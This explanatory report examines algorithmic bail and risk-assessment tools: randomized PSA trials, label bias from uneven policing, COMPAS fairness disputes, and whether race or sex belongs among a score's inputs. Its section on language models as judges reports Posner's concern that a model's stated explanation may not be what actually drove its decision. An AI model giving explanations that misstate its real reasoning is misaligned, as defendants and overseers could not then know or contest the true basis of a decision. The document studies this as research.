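Thirty people in each group would be arrested again if released, so an accurate risk score would rate both groups the same. But cash bail would cut the number to 5 in group A and raise it to 33 in group B, perhaps because some people would lose their jobs after a few days in jail. The estimate from Dane County implies that only about 5 percent of defendants there would be arrested again if released but not if given cash bail.

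Even in group A, the right decision depends on how much harm bail does. If setting bail for one person does a tenth as much harm as a new arrest, setting it for all 100 does as much harm as 10 arrests and prevents 25. If it does three-tenths as much harm, setting it for all 100 does as much harm as 30 arrests, so it isn't worth it.

Nobody can observe which type a particular person is, because each defendant gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues instead estimate averages by comparing defendants whose files looked alike but who got different decisions. They must assume that they have all the information that both influenced the judge and bears on the defendant's later behaviour. This assumption is unusually plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the files the judges worked from. They used an open-source language model to turn the officers' written statements into numbers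 for the analysis. The assumption could still fail if, for example, a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

The researchers varied the harm of cash bail, the harm of a new arrest after bail, and a penalty for "regret", which applies when the other decision would have ended without an arrest. Judges with the PSA did better over a wider range of settings when cash bail was treated as more harmful, as expected, since the PSA made them more lenient. Adding a small penalty for regret also favoured the PSA. Larger penalties added less to this advantage, because they also penalize releasing someone whom bail would have kept from a new arrest. At some settings, the data could not show whether judges did better with or without the PSA.

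Imai and colleagues also searched for the best simple decision rule at each setting. Accounting for what happens after bail could change the rule considerably. In one comparison, counting missed court dates after bail as a harm produced a rule that set bail much less often, even though the harm assigned to setting bail was the same.

The researchers have not built a triage score that a court could use, and someone would first have to choose these costs. Their main results don't compare racial groups, although 55 percent of the defendants were non-white. The Utah trial therefore provides little evidence so far about whether the PSA made decisions fairer by race.

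### Language models as judges

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a case description and recommend a decision without being trained on local court records. For the Dane County cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open-source model from Meta, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release.

Llama 3 was harsher than the judges and would have imposed much more needless cash bail in every group, including white and non-white defendants. Its false negatives generally did not differ significantly from theirs. The test doesn't show whether the model would have widened the racial gap.

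It is also a weak test of what language models can do. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and the researchers gave it only the PSA's few facts, while the judges could hear the lawyers and see the defendant. As with the PSA, the researchers did not adjust the model to set bail as often as the judges did. The result is a reason not to use an untested model to set bail, but it doesn't show how a newer model with the full case file would do.

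Other studies test language models on invented cases, like the vignettes psychologists have given to judges. Such studies can show whether a detail changes a decision, but not whether the decision was accurate.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 U.S. federal judges, this time using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. The researchers varied whether the description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Changing the model's instructions did not make it act more like the judges.

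Ignoring sympathy could be an advantage, especially if judges feel more of it for people like themselves, but it could also mean overlooking facts, such as remorse, that may justify a lighter sentence. Posner and Saran tested how GPT-4o applies legal rules, so their result doesn't show whether it would weigh such facts well or predict who will miss court.

Posner described a later experiment in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges, partly because the explanation a model gives may not be what led to its decision. A defendant who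 wants to challenge a bail decision needs to know the real reason for it.

Models can be much less consistent when the law leaves more room for judgment. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models from 2025 to sentence someone who had stolen from patients. The defendant was either a doctor or a receptionist, and everything else was the same. These are the average sentences in years:

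| Model | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 | 3.21 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 | 3.67 |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave no usable answer. In an earlier study, people sentenced high-status defendants to about eight months more than lower-status ones. Three of the other four models showed a smaller difference, and two of those three gave the doctor a slightly shorter sentence than the receptionist. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more. The choice of model could matter more than the defendant's job, since Gemini's sentence for the receptionist was nearly twice as long as DeepSeek's.

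This study was small, with at most ten usable answers per model for each version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In another of its cases, models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 3 to 9 out of 10. Liu did not test the effect of race.

The role assigned to a model can also change its decisions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views in controversial U.S. criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. The assigned views strongly affected how severe the verdicts were. Emotional statements by defendants could backfire, because the simulated jurors might treat them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. Sympathy had not affected GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes case, but there it was acting as an appeal judge rather than a juror. A court using a language model would therefore have to decide how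 to instruct it as well as which one to use.

None of these studies shows whether a current model treats Black and white defendants alike when they have the same misconduct potential. Testing this would require real cases, follow-up of the defendants, and a way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Results for older models can't replace such a test, because newer models may be better or worse in ways that are hard to predict.

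### Why the trials look worse for algorithms than New York did

The New York study estimated large gains from a model, while the Dane County trial found no benefit from the PSA. These results are compatible because the studies tested different things.

| | New York simulation | Dane County trial | Utah trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Machine-learning model with about fifty facts | PSA with nine factors | PSA with nine factors |
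| Main outcome in the analysis | Missed court | New arrest | New arrest |
| Decision | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or cash bail |
| Who decided | The model, in a simulation | Judges, with or without the score | Judges, with or without the score |
| Setting | Hearing | Hearing | Paper file |

The New York model was trained on local cases and matched the judges' jailing rate. The PSA's formula is not local, and Dane County's framework made the PSA's advice harsher than the county judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that results like these may depend on the particular tool. A good or poor result for one of these tools therefore doesn't show how well the other would work.

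The choice of tool explains only part of the difference, because a simple regression achieved about four-fifths of the New York model's gain. The results also differ partly because the simulation replaced the judges, while the trials gave them advice. In Dane County, seeing the PSA raised agreement with it by less than six percentage points, so even excellent advice could have improved only a small share of decisions.

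The decisions also had different consequences. In the simulation, jailing someone who would have missed court always prevented the absence, but a defendant given cash bail in Dane County could pay it, leave and still miss court. The score led to more small bail amounts for high-risk defendants but did not measurably change the number of days they spent in jail, so there was little reason to expect fewer missed court dates unless owing the money changed how people behaved.

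The trials are better evidence of what happens when a court gives its judges the PSA, while the simulation is better evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes about who is risky. Testing whether a court could correct those mistakes in practice would require a trial of a locally trained model, with a cut-off that matched the judges' own release rate and enough cases to detect a change of two or three percentage points.

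## Choosing the outcome to predict

Every comparison so far depends on what the researchers counted as a bad outcome. The New York model predicted missed court dates, while the Dane County analysis counted new arrests. People choose this outcome, called the label, before a computer calculates any weights, and the choice can matter more than the method. When the researchers trained the New York model to predict serious violent crime instead of missed court dates, the estimated reduction in serious violent crime more than quadrupled.

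### What each label counts

The law allows few reasons for detaining people before trial. Bao, Zhou and colleagues list preventing flight and violent crime among these reasons in *It's COMPASlicated*, citing two Supreme Court cases. Courts do not directly record flight or violent crime, so developers use a substitute that courts do record.

| Label | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
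| Any new arrest | Crimes that nobody reports or police do not solve | Wrongful arrests, and minor offenses that endanger nobody |
| New conviction | Real offenses where the case collapsed | Guilty pleas by innocent people |
| New violent arrest | Unreported and unsolved violence | Wrongful arrests |
| Any missed court date | How many other hearings the person attended | People who were ill, at work or without transport |
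| Deliberate flight | Flight that the court recorded only as a missed hearing | People the court wrongly thought had fled |

Convictions depend partly on the evidence available and on what prosecutors, defense lawyers and juries decide, although they look more reliable than arrests because the cases have gone through a court. Detention also puts pressure on people to plead guilty, so jailing someone can help produce the conviction that a model later treats as proof of risk.

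Arrests for violent crimes are more relevant to the legal decision than arrests in general, but they are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. Developers often use all arrests instead, which provide more data.

In surveys that Bao and colleagues cite, people say they missed court because of problems with scheduling, work and transport. These problems are more common among poorer defendants and vary by race. A yes-or-no label for missing court also treats someone who misses one hearing out of ten the same as someone who leaves the state before the first.

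The label can also affect the remedy. A judge who reads a high score as "flight risk" may think of jail, when a text message reminder or free childcare at the courthouse would have gotten the person to appear.

### How unequal policing becomes unequal risk

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses "label bias" for the error that arises when a model learns from an imperfect record of the outcome that matters. The error is especially serious when the record is less complete for one group than for another.

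Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 released defendants, and 200 people in each group commit an offense. Police patrol group A's neighborhoods heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but only 30 percent of group B's. The records then show new arrests for 100 people in group A (10 percent) and 60 in group B (6 percent).

A perfectly calibrated model will estimate an average risk of 10 percent for group A and 6 percent for group B, even though 20 percent of each group offended. It will pass every calibration test because the tests use the same arrest records. Collecting ten times as many records would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

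The effect on decisions can be much larger than the four-point gap. Suppose each group contains 400 people with a 35 percent chance of offending and 600 with a 10 percent chance. For the riskier people, the chance of a new *arrest* is 17.5 percent in group A and 10.5 percent in group B. If the court detains everyone above 12 percent, it will detain 400 people from group A and nobody from group B. Those 400 will include 260 of the 800 people in group A who would not have offended.

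Dividing each estimate by the group's arrest rate would correct it, since 10 percent divided by 0.5 and 6 percent divided by 0.3 both give 20 percent. In practice, these rates are unknown because nobody has a full count of the offenses.

### How closely arrests follow offending

The evidence of distortion is strongest for drug crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. According to a study cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, Seattle police concentrated on particular areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that many risk instruments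 still count drug arrests.

Some researchers answer that violent arrests avoid most of this problem, since police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for robbery than for carrying drugs. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, call violent arrest "the most unbiased criterion available". They point out that crime victims describe their attackers' race in roughly the proportions found in arrest records, and that self-reports of serious offending show similar racial differences. They also note that the chance of rearrest changes when a person's circumstances change, for example through drug treatment. This last point shows that arrests partly reflect behavior, but not that they reflect it equally well for each race.

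Their own study covered 33,074 people under federal supervision after a conviction. Among Black people, 31 percent were arrested again for any offense and 9 percent for a violent one, compared with 24 percent and 6 percent of white people. The gap in percentage points was smaller for violent arrests, but the ratio between the groups was larger. The racial difference therefore remained under the supposedly cleaner label of violent arrest.

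*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim about violent arrests with police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. It included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often a reported offense led to an arrest.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
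| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, unlike drugs, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders. Location explains much of this gap. In Memphis, where 89 percent of reported offenders in simple assaults were Black, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults. In Nashville, where 57 percent were Black, police made an arrest in 54 percent. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

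The researchers suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Both could be true, and the data are not enough to tell them apart.

Memphis and Nashville are close to a real example of groups A and B. If 20 percent of released defendants in each city committed a simple assault that someone reported, about 5 percent would be arrested again in Memphis and 11 percent in Nashville. A score trained on records from both cities could underestimate the risk of people in Memphis, most of them Black. That might keep some defendants out of jail, but it would also leave their victims less protected.

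Arrest rates also differ between offenses. Police make an arrest in only about a quarter of reported rapes, so a score trained on violent arrests may rate a sex offender as safer than someone who is equally likely to reoffend, but by committing an assault.

Some police agencies may leave unsolved cases out of these figures, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The figures also count most Hispanic people as white and cover only crimes known to the police. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police.

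Arrests for violent crimes are still probably a better label than all arrests, if only because they measure something courts are allowed to act on, but they are not a neutral record of violence. The all-arrests label mixes drug arrests, which tend to exaggerate Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants', with arrests for assault and robbery, which may understate it. The overall direction of that label's error probably varies from place to place.

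### What hidden offenses would do to the COMPAS figures

The recorded base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and this difference was enough to produce most of COMPAS's gap in false positive rates. One might therefore expect the gap to close if the difference turned out not to be real.

The 2020 paper by Fogliato and colleagues shows that the gap would probably not close. They imagined that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but that police missed more of the white reoffenders. About 120 of every 1,000 white defendants would then be undetected reoffenders. The effect on COMPAS's error rates depends on how COMPAS had scored those 120 people. The table shows the results for two possibilities.

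| | White, as recorded | White, if COMPAS scored the hidden reoffenders like people with no new arrest | White, if it scored them like people with a new arrest | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 23% | 16% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 54% | 48% | 28% |
| PPV | 59% | 67% | 77% | 63% |

In both cases, one gap in error rates grows and the other stays the same. The gap in false positive rates would shrink only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates only if it had flagged more than about 52 percent, so the two gaps could not both shrink. Northpointe's defense would also be weaker, because a medium or high score would now be correct more often for white defendants than for Black defendants.

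To keep the calculation simple, the researchers assume that the records are correct for Black defendants and that police arrested nobody falsely. They do not claim that these assumptions are realistic. The results would be different if the hidden offenses were mostly assaults by Black defendants.

Bao and colleagues point out that the COMPAS dataset's two-year follow-up includes arrests made after the original case had ended. Such an arrest is weak evidence about whether the court should have released the person before trial. The dataset's record of race is also unreliable. In one study they cite, officers' descriptions of the same person's race were inconsistent for every group except people recorded as Black.

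ProPublica also required two years of follow-up for people with no new arrest, but kept people with a new arrest even if less time had passed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people have a new arrest within two years, and 120 of another 500 people, followed for only one year, have a new arrest in that time. Keeping those 120 but dropping the other 380 gives a rate of 520 in 1,120, or 46 percent instead of 40 percent.

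Cofone and Khern-am-nuai corrected for this mistake. In the subset of the data they report on, 42 percent of Black defendants were rearrested, well below ProPublica's 51 percent. The mistake added only people who had been rearrested, so it made the PPVs too high but should not have affected ProPublica's false positive rates.

Bao and colleagues think the dataset is a poor test for new fairness methods, although computer scientists often use it as one. If the records are wrong, a method can equalize error rates in them and still treat people unequally.

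### Whether fairness costs public safety

A court that can detain only 100 people will prevent the most crime by detaining the 100 with the highest risk. If a fairness rule makes the court replace some of them with lower-risk people, the court will prevent less crime. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that, at least in theory, a court gives up "some degree of public safety" when its algorithm has to meet one of the usual fairness standards. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote and dispute this argument. Movva (2021) objects in *Fairness Deconstructed* that the argument equates a model's accuracy with public safety.

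Judging by arrest records, detaining 100 people chosen at random from group A seems to prevent 10 arrests, while detaining 50 from each of groups A and B seems to prevent only 8. But under either rule, 20 of the 100 people detained would have offended if released, so the fairer rule of detaining 50 from each group prevents just as many offenses. If police had caught the same share of offenders in both groups, the difference in arrests would have meant that the fairer rule prevented fewer offenses.

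Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that COMPAS resembles the first case. They first tested whether race itself affects COMPAS scores, applying three methods to 60,789 records. One gives extra weight to kinds of people who are rare in one racial group, to make the groups comparable. Another matches Black people with similar people of other races and discards anyone without a match. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to find similar people and compare their scores. They estimate that a Black person's score is 12 to 19 percent higher than that of an otherwise similar person of another race.

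The estimate's accuracy depends on which characteristics are used to judge two people similar. According to the text, these include criminal history, but the variables listed in the appendix do not include past arrests or convictions. Part of the gap might therefore reflect differences in criminal record.

They then tried to separate the bias in the data from the bias a model adds. In the data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk. In the predictions of a logistic regression trained on that data, they were 2.66 times as likely. The researchers attribute 79.42 percent of the final bias to the data and 20.58 percent to the model. But 20.58 percent is how much their measure of bias grew relative to its starting value, from 0.518 to 0.625. The model's share of the final bias is about 17 percent.

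It is also unclear what this result shows about COMPAS. According to the appendix, the regression seems to have been trained to predict COMPAS's own ratings, not later arrests. If so, the result shows that a model imitating COMPAS exaggerates the racial gap in COMPAS scores, not that COMPAS exaggerates the gap in arrest records.

Such exaggeration can happen even when a model's probabilities are correct. Suppose 60 percent of people with one kind of file are high risk, compared with 40 percent of people with another kind. A model that always picks the more likely label will label everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second.

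Next, the researchers built models that had to rate similar shares of Black and other defendants as high risk, a standard called statistical parity. They compared the predictions with later arrests for 1,244 people. The figures below come from adding up their published counts.

| | Standard model | Parity model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rated high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Other defendants rated high risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
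| Rated high risk, no new arrest | 90 | 3 |
| Rated low risk, new arrest | 231 | 421 |

By these counts, accuracy falls from 74 to 66 percent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these figures measure accuracy at predicting arrests, which are racially biased, and that the loss may disappear if one measures actual crime. They argue that the public is no less safe as long as the constraint corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest records.

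The argument is sound in principle, but the parity model is a poor example of it. The model reached parity by rating almost everyone as low risk, not by replacing some high-risk Black defendants with equally dangerous people from other groups. As a result, it rated 190 more people with a new arrest as low risk than the standard model did. Uneven policing means that some offenders in other groups escape arrest, but it does not make the people police did arrest innocent.

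Some of those 190 arrests may have been wrongful, and many were probably for minor offenses. In the Broward County data that Lin and colleagues used, arrests for violent offenses were less than a quarter as common as arrests of any kind. If courts should care only about violence, the relevant number is much smaller than 190. We can't tell how much smaller, because the published counts do not separate violent offenses from the rest.

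A second test, which aimed for equal error rates instead of parity, gives the researchers better support. By their counts, total errors barely changed, from 292 to 300, while the number of people rated high risk fell from 431 to 219. Needless high ratings fell from 141 to 39, but missed arrests rose from 151 to 261. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a new arrest. The error rates also remained unequal, with the constrained model missing 51 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 72 percent of the others who did.

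The researchers overstate their case when they say that no evidence shows Black people committing crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. Surveys support that claim for drug crimes. But in the victim surveys that Skeem and Lowenkamp cite, about 60 percent of robbery victims described their attackers as Black. Poverty and segregation may well explain such differences, but a bail court concerned with safety would still have to deal with them.

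Their second argument doesn't depend on arrests being biased. Computer scientists have found that many different models usually predict an outcome about equally well, and some produce smaller racial gaps. A developer who looks for such a model may be able to reduce the gap with little loss of accuracy. The New York study found something similar, since limiting how many Black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail barely increased missed court dates.

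A fairness constraint can reduce public safety, but it doesn't always. A fair test would compare results with and without the constraint at the same number of detentions, and would count violent offenses instead of all arrests.

### When a better label exists

Hospitals have faced a similar problem. A widely used algorithm was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but it measured medical need by health spending. Very ill people can have low spending if they have trouble getting treatment. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the algorithm gave fewer resources to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, as Movva summarizes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the same study among those showing that training a model on the outcome that matters can reduce racial inequality and improve accuracy.

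The hospital data included measures of patients' health as well as their costs, so the researchers could switch from predicting costs to predicting health. Courts have no comparable record of who offends. Some studies ask people about their own offending. Bao and colleagues say this improves the measurement of violence, but Fogliato and colleagues note that such data mostly cover young people in a few places. The results may not apply to adult defendants elsewhere.

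Courts can still choose less distorted labels. They could leave out drug arrests, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest, or use separate scores for particular crimes, as some instruments already do for violence between partners. The label for missed hearings should be easier to improve than the one for arrests, because a court can ask people why they missed a hearing and record the answer.

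## Choosing the inputs

After choosing an outcome to predict, developers decide which facts about a defendant the formula may use. Leaving out race, sex and anything closely tied to them can make a score fairer, but it can also make predictions worse for the people it was supposed to protect.

### What the common inputs bring in

Almost every common input differs by race. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) reports how often white and Black defendants in New York City had the characteristics that pretrial scores typically use. The white group includes Hispanic defendants.

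| Input | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Under 22 | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| Prior felony conviction | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Prior violent conviction | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Rearrested during an earlier pretrial release | 20.5% | 25.3% |
| Missed court before | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Current violent charge | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Current drug charge | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| Current drunk-driving charge | 6.9% | 2.7% |

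Past arrests predict future arrests partly because both depend on where police patrol. Arrest records also include cases that prosecutors dropped. The PSA mostly counts convictions instead, but convictions are not racially neutral either. In New York, Black defendants were 1.4 times as likely as white defendants to have a felony conviction, a wider gap than for earlier pretrial rearrests (1.2 times).

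Police and prosecutors choose the current charge, and no court has yet tested their decision. The charge's effect on the racial gap depends on which charges the formula counts, since violent charges were more common among Black defendants and drunk-driving charges among white defendants.

Young people are arrested again more often than older people, so scores typically include age. Black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so including age can widen the racial gap. A score can also give age too little weight. Research cited in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) underestimated reoffending among younger people and overestimated it among older people.

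Employment and housing are harder to defend as inputs, because a defendant gets a higher score for being poor. They can also make one detention lead to another. Someone jailed for a few days may lose their job, and if the form counts unemployment, they will get a higher score after the next arrest.

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reports that such concerns have led many developers to drop education, employment and ZIP code. It also cites a 1987 study in which leaving out factors correlated with race made predictions of reoffending 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate.

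### How a racial gap survives without race

Risk instruments in US courts leave out race, and *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes a clear consensus that they should. But scores can differ by race even when race is not an input.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 released defendants. In group A, 800 people live in the north of the city and 200 in the south. In group B, 200 live in the north and 800 in the south. In both areas, police rearrest 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

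In this example, 360 of the 1,000 people in the north were rearrested, and 240 of the 1,000 in the south. A model that uses only the neighborhood will therefore score everyone in the north at 36 percent and everyone in the south at 24 percent. The neighborhood has no effect of its own on rearrest. It predicts rearrest only because it is correlated with group membership, which is what people mean when they call an input a proxy for race.

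If the developers add race to the data, the computer will give neighborhood no weight because it adds nothing to the prediction. The developers can then choose whether to use race when scoring people.

| Model | Average score, group A | Average score, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood only | 33.6% | 26.4% |
| Race used to fit the weights and to score people | 40% | 20% |
| Race used only to fit the weights | 30% | 30% |

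Yang and Dobbie propose the approach in the last row. Their "colorblinding inputs" method uses race when setting the weights of the other inputs, but not when calculating each defendant's score. A second method estimates the weights from data on white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. Both could reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly detained, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of "Race Blind" Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*.

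The more familiar remedy is to ban both race and its proxies, but deciding which inputs to ban is hard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that nearly every input is somewhat correlated with race, and that even a strongly correlated one may be a legitimate reason for a decision. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no neutral definition of a proxy exists, so programmers make a political choice that judges used to make.

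Hiding race from a person is easier. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested a tool that redacts police reports so that prosecutors can decide on charges without knowing the suspect's race. The redacted reports allowed little more than a weakly informed guess at the suspect's race. A prosecutor who can't tell a suspect's race can't deliberately use it, but might still rely on facts that differ by race, as a formula does.

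### What happens when a score ignores sex

Women are rearrested less often than men with similar records. A formula that leaves out sex averages the two groups together, so it overstates women's risk.

The researchers Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp measured this in 14,310 people convicted of federal crimes. Federal officers use the PCRA, which leaves out sex, to decide how much supervision and help such people need. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes the results. In the "moderate" band, 52 percent of men were rearrested, compared with 37 percent of women. Among people with the same PCRA score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

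If that band contained 850 men and 150 women, the overall rearrest rate would be about 50 percent. An officer who applied that figure to everyone would overstate the women's risk by 13 percentage points and understate the men's by only 2. The error is larger for women because, as the smaller group, they have less influence on the average.

COMPAS has the same problem. In Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A court that took sex into account could therefore detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety.

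The obvious objection to including sex is that a man would get a higher score than a woman with an identical record because of something he can't change. Skeem and colleagues reply that women's lower risk can justify lighter sanctions as long as men's sanctions remain proportionate to their crimes. They also caution that nobody has established whether instruments that include sex overstate women's risk less than those that omit it. Wisconsin has used separate instruments for men and women, while New Jersey forbids pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender.

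Ordinary people seem more willing to accept sex than race as an input. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment on which traits should count when deciding whether two defendants are alike. They concluded that age and sex should count, but not race.

The PCRA results give some statistical support for treating race and sex differently. Black and white people with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest, so adding race as an input would have corrected little.

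### The case for using race

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that hiding race from a model is misguided and may do harm. They say developers should build the most accurate model they can, using race if it helps, and that anyone who wants a fairer result should then change how the predictions are used, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups. In college admissions data, they found that including race could lead to a fairer mix of admitted students who also performed better.

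This is possible because the same fact can mean different things in different racial groups. Suppose many students in one group pay for test coaching and few in the other do. A score of 1,200 is then more impressive in the second group. A model that includes race can adjust for this and identify the strongest students within each group, whereas a model without race applies one average rule to both. Similarly, a past arrest may be weaker evidence of risk for a defendant from a group that police watch closely.

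The argument is strong if the recorded outcome is accurate and the decision-maker will make the second adjustment. Both conditions may fail in bail courts. In the example of the two neighborhoods, using race to score people widened the gap in average scores from about 7 points to 20. Offsetting this would require a different cut-off for each group, which a court might be unwilling or legally unable to set. If the 20-point gap came from policing, the scores would also reflect the bias in the arrest records more fully than before.

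Many others object on principle to giving two defendants with identical records different scores because of their race, even if the scores are accurate on average. Using race only to fit the model's weights, and not to calculate each defendant's score, avoids this.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can make a model worse when the model predicts a stand-in for the real outcome, such as arrest instead of crime. Developers often assume that extra information can't hurt, because the computer will give a useless input little or no weight.

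Two hypothetical neighborhoods have 1,000 people each. In both, 400 people commit an offense every year and the other 600 never do. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested last year | 200 | 100 |
| Not arrested last year | 800 | 900 |
| Of those not arrested, will offend this year | 200 (25%) | 300 (33%) |
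| Of those not arrested, will be arrested this year | 100 (12.5%) | 75 (8%) |

A clean record is better evidence of good behavior in the heavily policed neighborhood, because an offender there would probably find it harder to avoid arrest. People with clean records there are less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will therefore wrongly rate them as the riskier group if it uses neighborhood as an input. Without that input, the model gives both groups the same score, which is a smaller error.

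The general rule is to drop an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more of the recorded outcome but less of the real one, or the reverse. If the recording errors are random, the usual advice to include more information holds.

Nobody can check the rule directly without data on actual offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, with real rearrests but simulated offenses. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed neighborhoods were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, a model with age and past arrests predicted the simulated offenses better than one that also included neighborhood. Including neighborhood improved the predictions when they assumed instead that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The simulation can't establish which assumption is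 true of the county.

Their evidence from health care is firmer because the hospital data included patients' costs and their later illnesses. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic data. The smaller model identified more of the seriously ill patients at every program size, and selected more Black patients.

A court can't detect this problem with an ordinary accuracy test, because a test against arrest records will tend to favor the model with the extra input. Developers have to justify an input by explaining why it should be related to crime itself and not only to being caught. This is also a reason to be cautious about using race, which may predict arrest for drug crimes much better than it predicts drug use or dealing.

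### Removing the gap from the inputs

Yang and Dobbie's methods stop an input from gaining weight as a stand-in for race. They do not address an input that is predictive in its own right but more common in one group for unfair reasons. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed a method for this problem in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025). The figures below come from their 2024 draft.

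Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and half of each group would commit misconduct if released. The model's only input is whether a defendant has a prior arrest, and police have arrested more people in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct, has a prior arrest | 350 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Would not commit misconduct, has a prior arrest | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 |

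Of the 1,000 people with a prior arrest, 600 would commit misconduct, compared with 400 of the 1,000 without one. A model that ignores group membership will score people with a prior arrest at 60 percent and people without one at 40 percent. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the average score is 50 percent in group A and 46 percent in group B. Among people who would commit misconduct, the gap is also 4 points.

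For any formula that adds up weighted inputs, this gap is

score gap = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

Each Γ is the difference in one input between groups with the same misconduct potential, and each β is that input's weight. Here Γ is 0.2, because a prior arrest is 20 percentage points more common in group A, and β is 20 points, so their product is 4 points.

To remove the gap, the researchers subtract Γ from the input for everyone in group A. A prior arrest then counts as 0.8 instead of 1, and no prior arrest counts as −0.2 instead of 0. They then fit the weights again. In group A, the new scores are 58.3 percent for people with a prior arrest and 37.5 percent for people without one. In group B, they are 62.5 and 41.7 percent. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the average score is now 47.9 percent in both groups.

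In this example, the new scores are also more accurate, because they exactly match the real rates for each kind of person. That happens only because the two groups have the same base rate.

In real data, nobody knows whether people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released. Arnold and colleagues again used the near-random assignment of New York defendants to judges, some of whom released 85 percent or more of their defendants. For each input, they calculated the share of each judge's released defendants who both had that fact on record and committed misconduct. They then extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent and used the result to estimate each Γ.

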